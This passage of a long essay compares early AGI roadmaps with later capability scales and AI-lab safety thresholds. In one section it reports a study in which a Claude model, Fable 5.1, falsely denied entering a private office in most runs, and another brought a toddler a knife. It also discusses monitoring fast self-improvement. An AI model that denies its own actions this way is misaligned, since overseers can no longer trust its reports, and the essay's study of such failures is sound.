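Readers of the post suggested several tests that might avoid the problem. Josh Jordan proposed the Hutter Prize, which rewards better compression of text, on the theory that a program has to understand text to compress it well. Goertzel answered that the easiest way to make a small gain was to adjust an existing compressor, which would teach little about general intelligence. He thought a humanlike mind connected to a compressor might do extremely well, but he did not see how the prize could measure anything in between.

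On a mailing list, Russell Wallace argued that one test could never measure generality and that researchers should combine many. Tim Tyler suggested having a machine generate the tests, as Legg had reported doing. Goertzel replied that somebody would still have to decide how much each kind of test counted, and that different weights would put different systems ahead. Sloman's points table had the same weakness.

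Goertzel later tried to reward generality directly. In *A cognitive API and its application to AGI intelligence assessment*, Goertzel and Yu (2014) proposed a standard set of simple requests covering the main aspects of humanlike intelligence. A system could use any method to answer them, but its score would depend on how well it answered by compact means. This should penalize a bundle of separate programs, although it leaves open how to measure compactness fairly across very different designs. In a survey the same year, Goertzel still described measures of partial progress as "controversial and problematic".

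Researchers may not need a number to compare AI systems. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that people can sometimes compare two things without being able to measure either. One system may clearly be more intelligent than another while a third cannot be ranked against either, as on Yudkowsky's grid. There may also be no natural unit of intelligence, so "twice as intelligent" would mean nothing. Researchers have kept looking for a measure anyway. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, wrote for Google DeepMind that the field still lacked empirical tools for evaluating general intelligence.

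### Could anyone recognise a failing project?

If poor early results are normal even for good projects, as Goertzel and Wigmore argue, then those results can't help tell good projects from bad ones. A team about to succeed and a team whose six components will never work together could both use the argument to ask for more time. Suppose one AGI project in ten has a sound design, and 95% of both sound and unsound projects produce nothing impressive in their first five years. After five disappointing years, the chance that a given project is sound is still one in ten, so the argument is a reason not to give up on the project but doesn't justify funding it.

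Goertzel told a reader that a team can measure its progress by its own theory. If the theory requires ten components and eight work as it predicts, the team has good reason to continue. But he acknowledged that those measurements mean something only to people who find the theory plausible. The hard part was finding a measure based purely on what a system accomplishes, for people who don't understand its internals or believe in its principles.

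Goertzel thought testers might measure progress by giving each system a wide range of very different, unannounced tasks and watching it learn them. He predicted that most AGI systems would do very poorly until their parts began to work together, then improve suddenly, and then make steady progress. He called the sudden improvement the "AGI Sputnik Moment". If he was right, even this test would show donors almost nothing until the project had nearly succeeded.

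A deadline would help more. Suppose half of all sound projects make the sudden improvement within 15 years, and unsound ones never do. If a project has not made it by then, the chance that it is sound drops from one in ten to about one in nineteen. This is a slow way to learn that a plan has failed, and it works only if the planners have committed to a date, as Yudkowsky and the company that developed HAL had both done.

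## How far did the projects get, and in what order did machines gain these abilities?

None of the projects built a general intelligence, and most got no further than the early milestones on their own lists. Webmind closed first, on 2 April 2001. A week later, in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) recalled that the company's 1998 seed money was enough for only a few months. To earn income, the founders used parts of the unfinished AI to predict financial markets from the news. Yudkowsky had feared that investors would divert a project like this, but Webmind's founders chose to do so themselves. The predictor sold slowly. The thinking machine was also behind schedule, because Goertzel had no experience of large software projects and much of the difficulty was plain engineering. More than once, investors' money arrived only a couple of hours before payroll was due.

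At the project's peak, 50 scientists and engineers were working on Webmind. In April 2001, Goertzel wrote in *The Webmind AI Engine* that they had finished a detailed design and much of the code. Version 1.0 was supposed to converse in simple English, forecast economic data and adjust its own settings. Novamente inherited the ideas, and by Goertzel's account it was still at the infantile stage in 2007. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, he showed a simulated dog in the virtual world Second Life and said the work needed money and C++ programmers, according to The New Atlantis (2009). He later rebuilt the system as OpenCog and then OpenCog Hyperon. He does not seem to have announced that any version reached the concrete stage.

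The Singularity Institute apparently never got as far as a choreographed thought. Yudkowsky had planned to start building when funding arrived, but over the next decade the Institute turned to theoretical work on making such a machine safe. By 2024 the Institute, now called MIRI, was urging governments to stop the development of superhuman AI.

Voss kept going longest with something like his original plan, which was to develop perception before language. According to Voss and Jovanović's *Concepts is All You Need* (2023), his early prototypes could see, hear and touch things in a simulated world. The commercial versions, which his company sold for years, concentrated on speech and text, and by 2023 the system no longer had its other senses.

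Voss says those products brought in more than $100 million in revenue. In late 2024 the company returned to AGI, removed the hand-written rules and restored vision. About a year later it had 12 people, roughly half of them "AI Psychologists" who write lessons and tests for the system. The team reported that the system had the language and reasoning of a three- or four-year-old child, and they were working on age five. Voss says they check each stage with their own benchmarks and standard cognitive tests, but he gives no scores. FUTO's *Beyond LLMs* (2026), a talk announcement from February 2026, still described the system as a "proto-AGI" on its way to human level.

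### The dates

| Forecast | Made | Due | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel: first version of Webmind's AI | April 2001 | late 2002 to early 2003 | funding |
| Goertzel: it can rewrite its own code | April 2001 | about 2005 | funding |
| Ai Research: an "adult" HAL passes the Turing test | August 2001 | 2011 | none |
| Yudkowsky: the likeliest years for the Singularity | October 2001 | 2008 to 2010 | no nuclear war or similar disaster |
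| Goertzel: a "positive Singularity" | 2006 | 2016 | a serious effort |

All these dates passed without the predicted result. Yudkowsky's forecast is the easiest to score because he gave odds. In October 2001 he asked the Extropians to imagine that everything they did had to be finished by 2008. When Spike Jones took this as a prediction, Yudkowsky (2001) protested in *Re: Posthuman Politics* that it was only an exercise, though he thought planning for beyond 2030 was "pretty silly". The next day he described his estimate as a curve that peaked at 2008–2010 and fell below 5% at 2005 and 2020.

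It is unclear whether he meant 5% for the single year 2020 or for all the time from then on. If he meant the latter, he gave odds of less than one in twenty to what happened. If he meant the single year, his forecast was less wrong, but it still put most of the probability before 2020. His conditions were met, since there was no nuclear war and the Institute survived. Jones expected to wait about fifty years, so his forecast can't be judged yet.

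Goertzel's forecasts are harder to judge because he did not get the money he asked for. He also doesn't seem to have specified how much effort would count as really trying, so nobody could show that the ten-year forecast was wrong. Voss now writes that about 50 more people could finish his system within 18 to 24 months. A quarter of a century earlier, Goertzel gave the same time frame for Webmind's first version, also on condition that he got more resources.

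Machines eventually met Webmind's goal of conversing in simple English. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which far exceeded that goal, at the end of 2022, about twenty years after Goertzel's date. ChatGPT was a large language model, a neural network that learns mainly by predicting text. None of the early roadmaps had proposed to reach general intelligence that way.

### Number

The last milestone on Yudkowsky's symbol track was a system forming the concept of "number" for itself. Current models can use numbers. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In July 2026, AFP reported that systems from two Chinese companies had earned full marks on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems.

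Language models can also apply numbers to objects. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test in which models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and then faced ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. In one task, the robot had to move the beads on an abacus to add a number to the one already there, and GPT-6.2 Astra got the right answer in all ten scenes.

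This isn't what Yudkowsky asked for, though, because a language model has no separate symbol for "three" that programmers could delete and watch form again, and it learned from text in which people had already worked out numbers and written about them at length. Somebody could in principle train a model on text with every trace of "three" removed, but cleaning the text would take an enormous amount of work and the result would be hard to interpret. A 2026 model would probably pass his test with the ten gates, which would show that it could find the rule "choose five", but we would learn little about where its idea of five came from.

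### Mazes and unfamiliar games

Machines have most clearly met Voss's maze-explorer milestone, which required a system to learn its world without task-specific programming. ARC-AGI-3 gives a model games with no instructions, so it has to discover the goal as well as the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. In a run with that reasoning preserved, it needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median person in a group of about 500 members of the public.

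One of the games is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In a separate trial, where Astra could also run code, it wrote a maze solver, added rules for combat, and then modelled the patrols. It wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened on the screen. Voss had forbidden his engineers to write task-specific code, but he would probably not have objected to the engine writing it.

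The same scores count toward the 2012 video-game scenario, but only toward its easier games. ARC Prize's games are turn-based, with fixed rules and definite goals, whereas the scenario also included games like *Half-Life*.

### Hidden objects

Goertzel's early test for Novamente was whether it remembered that a hidden object still existed. The nearest recent evidence comes from Ember-0, a set of 16 tasks that the robotics company XDOF runs thirty times each on a real two-armed robot. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 量子位, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2% of attempts on average, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It lists finding a covered marker pen among the tasks on which the new model did noticeably better.

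Finding the pen is weaker evidence than a baby's search under a cloth, because a robot that lifts every object in turn will find a pen without having any belief about where it is. An experiment in simulation suggests that memory is a weak point. With a full record of its earlier steps, GPT-6 Astra put a block into a box in all four layouts, but without the record it succeeded in only two, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. In both failures it picked up the block and then kept repeating the same move. Four layouts are very few, but these systems seem to keep track of a scene partly because the software around them supplies a record of their earlier steps each time they act. They probably have object permanence, but these results do not establish it.

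### The ladder

Nobody seems to have staged Sloman's ladder episode with a current system, so its steps can only be judged from similar tasks. In the humanoid test of physical skills, every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without disturbing a package. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes overall, and the next best model in 43. The models were much worse at handling household objects, so they probably couldn't build a ladder from rungs and rails. Across 90 attempts by all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

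Sloman's meta-scenarios also require the robot to explain what it did. The Edinburgh robot Freddy could act but could not explain its actions. Language models have nearly the opposite problem, since they can talk well about situations that they handle badly. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on six everyday situations, first in text and then in control of a simulated robot. In text, the models nearly always behaved well. With the robot, they often misunderstood where they were or what was around them, and one model brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

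In 62 of 100 runs, another model, Fable 5.1, denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. Sloman's ladder questions would not catch this kind of failed meta-scenario, because a fluent and plausible answer can be false. Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

### Coffee

The best evidence on the 2012 coffee test comes from Robots' Last Exam, a set of simulated workplaces that opened to the public on 28 November 2026 and was described on the Chinese news site Sina (新浪科技, *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」*, 2026). Like a new employee, the model is told what to deliver, such as a latte, and has to work out the steps. The first round had 16 complete jobs. Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of them using two free-floating grippers and a movable camera, while Claude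 Opus 5.5 completed two and GPT-6.2 Astra one with the same setup. All nine models failed all 16 jobs when they had to use a simulated robot with real joints and a wheeled base.

Long jobs are hard partly because errors accumulate. Opus 5.5 completed 49% of 80 subtasks when each began from a correct starting point. A job with five such steps would succeed only about 3% of the time if the steps were independent. The odds are worse in a real job, because a mistake in one step, such as badly pressed coffee grounds, also spoils the next. Fable 5.2 did better by checking and correcting its work, and by writing code to do so, but it took about five hours on an average job.

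To check whether the simulator was understating the models' abilities, the exam's developers ran the same control programs in simulation and on a real robot for three simpler tasks: pouring water, wiping a whiteboard and lifting a rubbish bag. The programs succeeded 85.6% of the time on the real robot, 8 to 13 percentage points lower than in simulation, depending on the task, so the simulator probably didn't cause the zero scores. Current systems have not passed Hall's test, which is harder still because the robot has to enter a stranger's real home and find everything first.

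### Which orders held

Machines did not gain abilities in the order Voss proposed, with perception before language. They learned to hold conversations and solve olympiad mathematics problems while still unable to put away dishes. Piaget's order, which Goertzel borrowed, did not hold either, because formal reasoning arrived before reliable handling of objects. Reed was closer in putting language first, but the models did not learn grammar through patient conversations with people, as his method proposed.

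Goertzel was more accurate than Yudkowsky in their 2002 argument over whether a machine would master human language or source code first. Language models became fluent in conversation before they could do a programmer's day of work, and they learned to program from human code, as Goertzel had expected. Whether they can redesign themselves is a separate question.

Sloman claimed only a partial order, which was harder to get wrong. Later results with cloth support his caution that the ladder example involved only rigid objects. In Ember-0, models failed to unfold a T-shirt in all 143 valid attempts before GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded, and no system completed the laundry task in the humanoid test.

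Much of Yudkowsky's list cannot be judged as passed or failed. Choreographed thoughts, the three tracks and the move from Flare to machine code all assume a system that programmers assemble from parts they understand. So do Goertzel's stages of inference control. The leading models have no separate controller whose log could be checked to see whether they had moved up a stage. It would be wrong to count these milestones as failures of current AI, or as passed because the models are impressive.

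Machines' physical abilities may soon catch up with their language abilities. The robotics firm Playground tracks five benchmarks on which the best system could do 25% of tasks reliably in August 2026 and 43% three months later. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. If the pace holds, Playground expects the best system to finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark within a year. Earlier forecasts collected by Bhamidipaty and colleagues give reason for caution. In 1983 an analyst predicted that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and in 2005 a South Korean minister promised one in every household by 2020.

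How a language model controls a robot also matters. Anthropic found that language models mostly fail when they have to drive the robot's joints themselves, but can do real tasks when they supervise a trained controller. Perhaps animal-level skill is a separate ability that a language model can get from another system, rather than the foundation for language that Voss thought it was.

### Did the machines skip something?

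In September 2026, after GPT-6 Astra came out, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought so too. AGI Society noted that neither gave a definition or a test. Goertzel had written that "we're not there yet" in Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI*. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh objected that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence and doubted that a single test for AGI would ever exist.

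Voss goes further and thinks language models cannot reach general intelligence at all. Voss and Jovanović argue that a model's concepts come from patterns in its training data, not from the features of real things, and that these concepts stay fixed once training ends. A person can retain new knowledge and use it to correct older beliefs. Voss considers this kind of learning the most basic requirement of general intelligence.

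Some evidence supports the complaint about real things. In the simulated tests that 新智元 described, a model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it, though it had surely read about pot handles thousands of times. Once the instructions mentioned the handles, it lifted the pot easily with both hands.

The complaint about learning is less clear-cut. In the humanoid test, the models practised, wrote down what worked, and began each new scene with those notes. This is a form of learning, although it leaves the network unchanged. Voss could reply that a model has to reread its notes every time and may never reconcile them with what it learned in training. Astra's jump from 62.7% to 99.9% also shows how much can depend on the memory that engineers build around a model. But Voss's 2002 criterion did not specify where the knowledge had to be stored, and GPT-6 Astra meets that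 criterion across a wide range of games.

Voss's direct comparison dates from August 2023, when his company gave three systems 419 simple facts and asked 737 questions about them. His system, Aigo, scored 89%, Anthropic's Claude 2 scored 35%, and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored less than 1%. But that version of GPT-4 could process only about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) at once, probably too few for the whole exercise, and newer models can process far more. The company also designed the test itself, although Voss and Jovanović had recommended that outsiders write such tests so that builders don't end up measuring what their system happens to be able to do.

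Voss's stated target is a system that can learn any cognitive task a smart, educated remote worker can learn. By his account, his own system is still learning to reason like a five-year-old. The leading models have not met a standard of that kind either, and Voss is right that something is missing. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group sets for its employees.

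## How do later capability scales differ from the early roadmaps?

Epoch AI graded the models' finished work without considering how they produced it. Most scales that researchers and companies now use to track AI do the same. The early planners usually tried to specify what a machine needed inside it or what it should learn first, an approach that gradually faded.

Anders Sandberg, who had joked about Molloy's list in 2001, compiled his own in *AI milestones* (Sandberg, 2012). Most entries are feats, such as winning at backgammon or driving across a desert. He asked readers what "actually" mattered, because academics can easily overstate a result or rig a demonstration.

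*A Roadmap towards Machine Intelligence* (2015), by Tomas Mikolov, Armand Joulin and Marco Baroni of Facebook's AI laboratory, still followed the older style of planning. It proposed training a machine to communicate and learn in a simulated world made of text, where a scripted teacher would set tasks and give rewards. The learner would start without any language, pick up simple commands, combine them in new ways, and eventually deal with people and the internet. HAL's trainers had tried something similar by hand. The paper described the lessons in more detail than the learner, so the order in its roadmap came mainly from the curriculum.

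In 2016 the Czech company GoodAI set up the AI Roadmap Institute to compare such plans. Its staff redrew roadmaps as diagrams in a common format and compared GoodAI's curriculum with Facebook's. In 2017 they also mapped ways companies might avoid a dangerous race to build AGI. But within a few years, large language models had learned many of the intended skills from ordinary text, without a graded course of lessons. Their developers needed ways to measure systems that nobody had designed part by part.

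### Levels and profiles

"Levels of AGI", a 2023 position paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known capability scale. It rates systems by how well they perform and whether they are narrow or general.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
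| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None |

A general system has to reach a level's minimum performance on most non-physical tasks, so its rating depends on its weaker abilities. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and a system must reach that minimum on 90 of them. A system at the 99th percentile on 80 tasks and the 40th on the other 20 would be rated Emerging, which is lower than the Competent rating for a system at the 51st percentile on 95 tasks.

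Morris and colleagues left the choice of benchmark tasks to later work and did not set a pass mark, though they thought the required share of tasks would be very high but probably below 100%. Nobody can therefore say definitively which level GPT-6 Astra has reached. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that a system need not be simply narrow or general. A model that can do half of all office tasks, for example, is neither. Their paper *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) proposed five grades of generality instead of two.

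OpenAI had its own five levels, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024. In order, they are chatbots, "reasoners", agents that take actions, "innovators" that help with invention, and AI that can do the work of an organisation. At the time, the company placed itself at level 1 and close to level 2. By late 2026 models were working as agents and helping with research, which fits levels 3 and 4, but OpenAI does not seem to have published a test for any of the levels. The order also fits the company's products better than machines in general, since the creature in Voss's maze took actions without being able to hold a conversation.

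*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) was more specific. It defined AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and tested ten broad abilities taken from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, each worth 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, with zero for storing long-term memories. One co-author, Christian Szegedy, is apparently the same person who asked Goertzel for precise tasks and measures in 2002.

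Equal weighting has the same problem as Sloman's points table. A system with full marks for nine abilities and none for long-term memory would score 90%, the same as a system that scored 90% on every ability, but the first system could not retain what it learned on its first day in a job. Hendrycks and colleagues also published the separate scores, which are more useful than the total.

In DeepMind's 2026 successor to the levels, Burnell and Kelly compare a system with people on each of ten faculties, including perception, attention, memory and social cognition. This produces a profile of strengths and weaknesses rather than a single total. Morris and colleagues compared a system with adults who already had the relevant skill, whereas Burnell and Kelly want a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education. A program that wrote legal contracts better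 than most adults in that sample might still be worse than most lawyers.

Testers would keep the tasks secret, and an independent party would check the tasks and the results. The tests should isolate each faculty so researchers can diagnose weaknesses. Tom Michael had warned in 2011 that such tasks would probably be the easiest for narrow programs, although a program would now have to do well on all ten faculties. The paper's profiles describe imaginary systems. Burnell and Kelly found large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition, and Google DeepMind launched a public competition to help fill them.

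Shane Legg connects these frameworks to the early roadmaps. He suggested the name AGI (in 2001 according to Burnell and Kelly, in about 2002 according to Goertzel), helped Voss write his criticism of rival projects, and co-wrote both DeepMind papers. In 2002 he and Voss criticised Cyc for how it got its concepts, whereas the first principle in the 2023 paper is to judge what a system can do, not how it does it. Legg wrote that paper with seven other people, so it is weak evidence that he changed his mind. He and Voss also wanted systems that learn new skills, and Morris and colleagues still require this.

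### Measuring difficulty in human time

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a different unit of task difficulty, the time a skilled person takes to do the task. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. Contractors try tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR usually averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times. METR uses the results to fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.

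Suppose a model has even odds of completing a two-hour task, and its odds halve each time the task doubles in length. It would complete a third of four-hour tasks and a fifth of eight-hour tasks, but two-thirds of one-hour tasks and four-fifths of half-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon would be two hours and its 80% horizon half an hour.

The real results are more uneven. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and the model usually finishes them much faster.

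In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is about 17.5 times GPT-5's horizon, or slightly more than four doublings, though the two measurements come from different sets of tasks.

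METR tested judgement separately. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff asked models to design new evaluations and considered none of the results useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. A week-long horizon therefore does not mean a model can do any job a person could finish in a week.

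Multiplying task length by the same factor may not raise difficulty by the same amount either. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A chart that measures progress in doublings of task length can make it look steadier than it was.

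The sharpest complaint is that METR horizons overstate how much real work AI can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimated METR horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a model with an estimated horizon of 33 hours could reliably handle about one hour of messy company work. METR cautions that its tasks are much cleaner than most jobs and suit someone new to a project.

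### Combining benchmarks into one number

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no natural unit such as hours. Epoch AI estimates an ability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, from many published scores. The expected score depends on the gap between ability and difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 0.1, a model 10 points above that difficulty should score 73%, and one 30 points above should score 95%. Another 10 points would raise the score by only about three percentage points, so the benchmark then does little to distinguish strong models. Epoch can then rely on harder benchmarks and link them to the old ones through models tested on both.

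Epoch set the scale by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra. Six days later it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that scores on a capability index can usually be used to rank models but not to show how much better one is than another. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, which was 20 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but on this view those gaps don't show that the second improvement was larger. A degree Celsius is the same size anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody has shown that a point on a capability index always represents the same amount of ability. Wang had drawn a similar distinction between comparing intelligence and measuring it. This problem matters most when people use the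 index to calculate how fast AI is improving.

### The superhuman coder

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes how AI might begin to automate its own development. One of its main milestones is the superhuman coder. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI system that completes coding tasks, on average, 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 of these agents for each of its human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget.

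To meet the definition, a company with 200 research engineers would need to be able to run 6,000 agents on a twentieth of its computers. Each agent would finish a task in an hour that takes the best engineer 30 hours, so together they would do as much coding as 180,000 copies of that engineer. They would not need to be good at choosing which experiments to run, because the definition covers only coding.

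Lifland and Jurkovic also list steps toward the milestone, so their forecast resembles an early roadmap more than the other scales do. The first step is to score very high on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The system must then reliably complete month-long projects with clear instructions and tests. Next it must work on codebases of more than 500,000 lines, and then do so with only a vague description and no tests. After that it must handle several connected projects, then the actual projects of AI companies, and finally do all this at the required speed and cost.

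Each step includes the requirements of the previous one and adds another, so the steps form a single sequence by definition, which Yudkowsky's tracks were not guaranteed to do. Lifland's median estimates for the gaps after RE-Bench add up to 42.5 months of progress at the 2024 pace, and the professional forecasters' to 74.6 months. These totals are rough because medians don't add exactly. The forecast also accounts for AI speeding up the research along the way.

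In April 2025, Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was 2030, Jurkovic's was 2028 and the professional forecasters' was 2033. Lifland's 80% range ran from 2026 to after 2050. Such a wide range shows the uncertainty more openly than a single deadline, but only a very long delay would prove it wrong. No company seems to have announced having such a coder.

### Comparing early and late

| Roadmap or scale | What it measures | Assumes a design? | Helps decide what to build next? | Who can check it? | Steps on one line? |
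|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's milestones | Mostly mechanism | Yes | Yes | The builders | No |
| Voss's plan | Behaviour, without task-specific programming | Partly | Yes | Outsiders with a copy of the engine | Partly |
| Goertzel's stages | Mostly control of inference | Yes | Partly | The builders | Yes |
| Sloman's scenarios | Behaviour, without ad hoc solutions | No | Partly, by working backwards | Observers, except for the ban on ad hoc solutions | No |
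| Levels of AGI | Behaviour | No | No | Nobody fully, without a benchmark | Only within the narrow or general column |
| OpenAI's levels | Behaviour | No | Only broadly | Mainly OpenAI | Yes |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Behaviour | No | By exposing weak abilities | Anyone with the tests | Yes, if one uses the total |
| METR's time horizon | Behaviour | No | No | Mainly METR | Yes |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Behaviour | No | No | Anyone with the benchmark scores | Yes |
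| Superhuman coder | Behaviour, speed and cost | No | By listing missing abilities | The company | Yes |

One large advantage of the later scales is that they do not assume a design, so they can rank models from rival companies even when those companies keep their methods secret. Sloman's scenarios came closest to this among the early proposals, but a project would have had to build a robot before using them.

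A builder learns less from a low score on the later scales than from a failed step on an early roadmap. A team that fails Yudkowsky's step 3d1 knows that its system cannot yet form "three billiard balls" and roughly which component to repair. A team whose model has a three-hour time horizon cannot tell from that figure what to repair. Tests of separate abilities help more, but even a zero for long-term memory does not show whether to change the network, the training or the software around it.

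Behaviour can be as hard for outsiders to check as mechanisms. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), only about 15% of its tasks were public. METR has good reason to keep the rest private, since a model could learn published answers in training. When METR excluded the public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell by 40%, although the high scores behind the difference seemed legitimate. Because most of the tasks are private, outsiders have to trust METR, much as a builder in Sloman's scheme would have had to trust the keeper of the secret scenarios. With the superhuman coder, they would have to trust the company, because only it knows its computing budget and how fast its best engineer works.

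A single scale is convenient for charts and rules, but someone has to choose the weights or the tasks. A model's standing on the Epoch index may not match its standing on Epoch's own office work. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 on the index but came well behind it on the office work. The early partial orders would have left those two models unranked, which seems closer to the truth.

### From safety deadlines to thresholds

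Yudkowsky's 2001 deadlines required a team to finish particular safety work before its AI could modify itself in particular ways. AI companies now have thresholds that serve a related purpose. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The cause must plausibly be AI doing that research, not just more computing power or other inputs.

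In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in a private version of the report and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. These measurements are not good enough for a rule that depends on whether a number is above or below 2.0.

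METR then studied Anthropic from the inside. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent over eleven weeks there and held about fifteen interviews. Using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, they found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

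Lewis's objection applies here. If a point near 170 is easier to gain than a point near 140, part of the measured acceleration comes from the scale, and if it is harder, the real acceleration is larger than measured. METR had evidence besides the index, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of what its staff had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster.

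Cotra read the assessment and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published it, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The rule covers both observed and expected acceleration, so the two conclusions are closer than they sound. But a company that relies on expected acceleration can declare the threshold met without settling whether the observed acceleration is enough to meet it.

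Including expectations is sensible, much like Yudkowsky's advice to add each part of an AI's safety structure one step early, but a forecast can still come too late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

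Anthropic's threshold is in some ways closer to Yudkowsky's improvements counter than to his deadlines, because the threshold and the counter both compare a current rate with a normal one. His counter would sound an alarm at 50 times the normal daily rate, whereas Anthropic's threshold is only twice the earlier pace. But the counter was supposed to run inside the program and check every improvement. METR's assessment took more than eleven weeks, during which, by its central estimate, Anthropic's models would have made progress that previously took about 21 weeks. That is fast enough to catch a doubling that unfolds over a year, but far too slow for the takeoff of "weeks or hours" that worried Yudkowsky in 2001.

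The threshold, as Cotra describes it, also measures only speed. Yudkowsky's deadlines set requirements for the AI's goals, such as that by a certain point the AI must treat them as possibly mistaken. Nobody knew how to check that in 2001, and measuring research speed is no substitute, since a company could double its pace whether its models' goals were good or bad. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR's finding puts progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. If so, less time remains to find out what the models' goals are.

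### The case for looking inside

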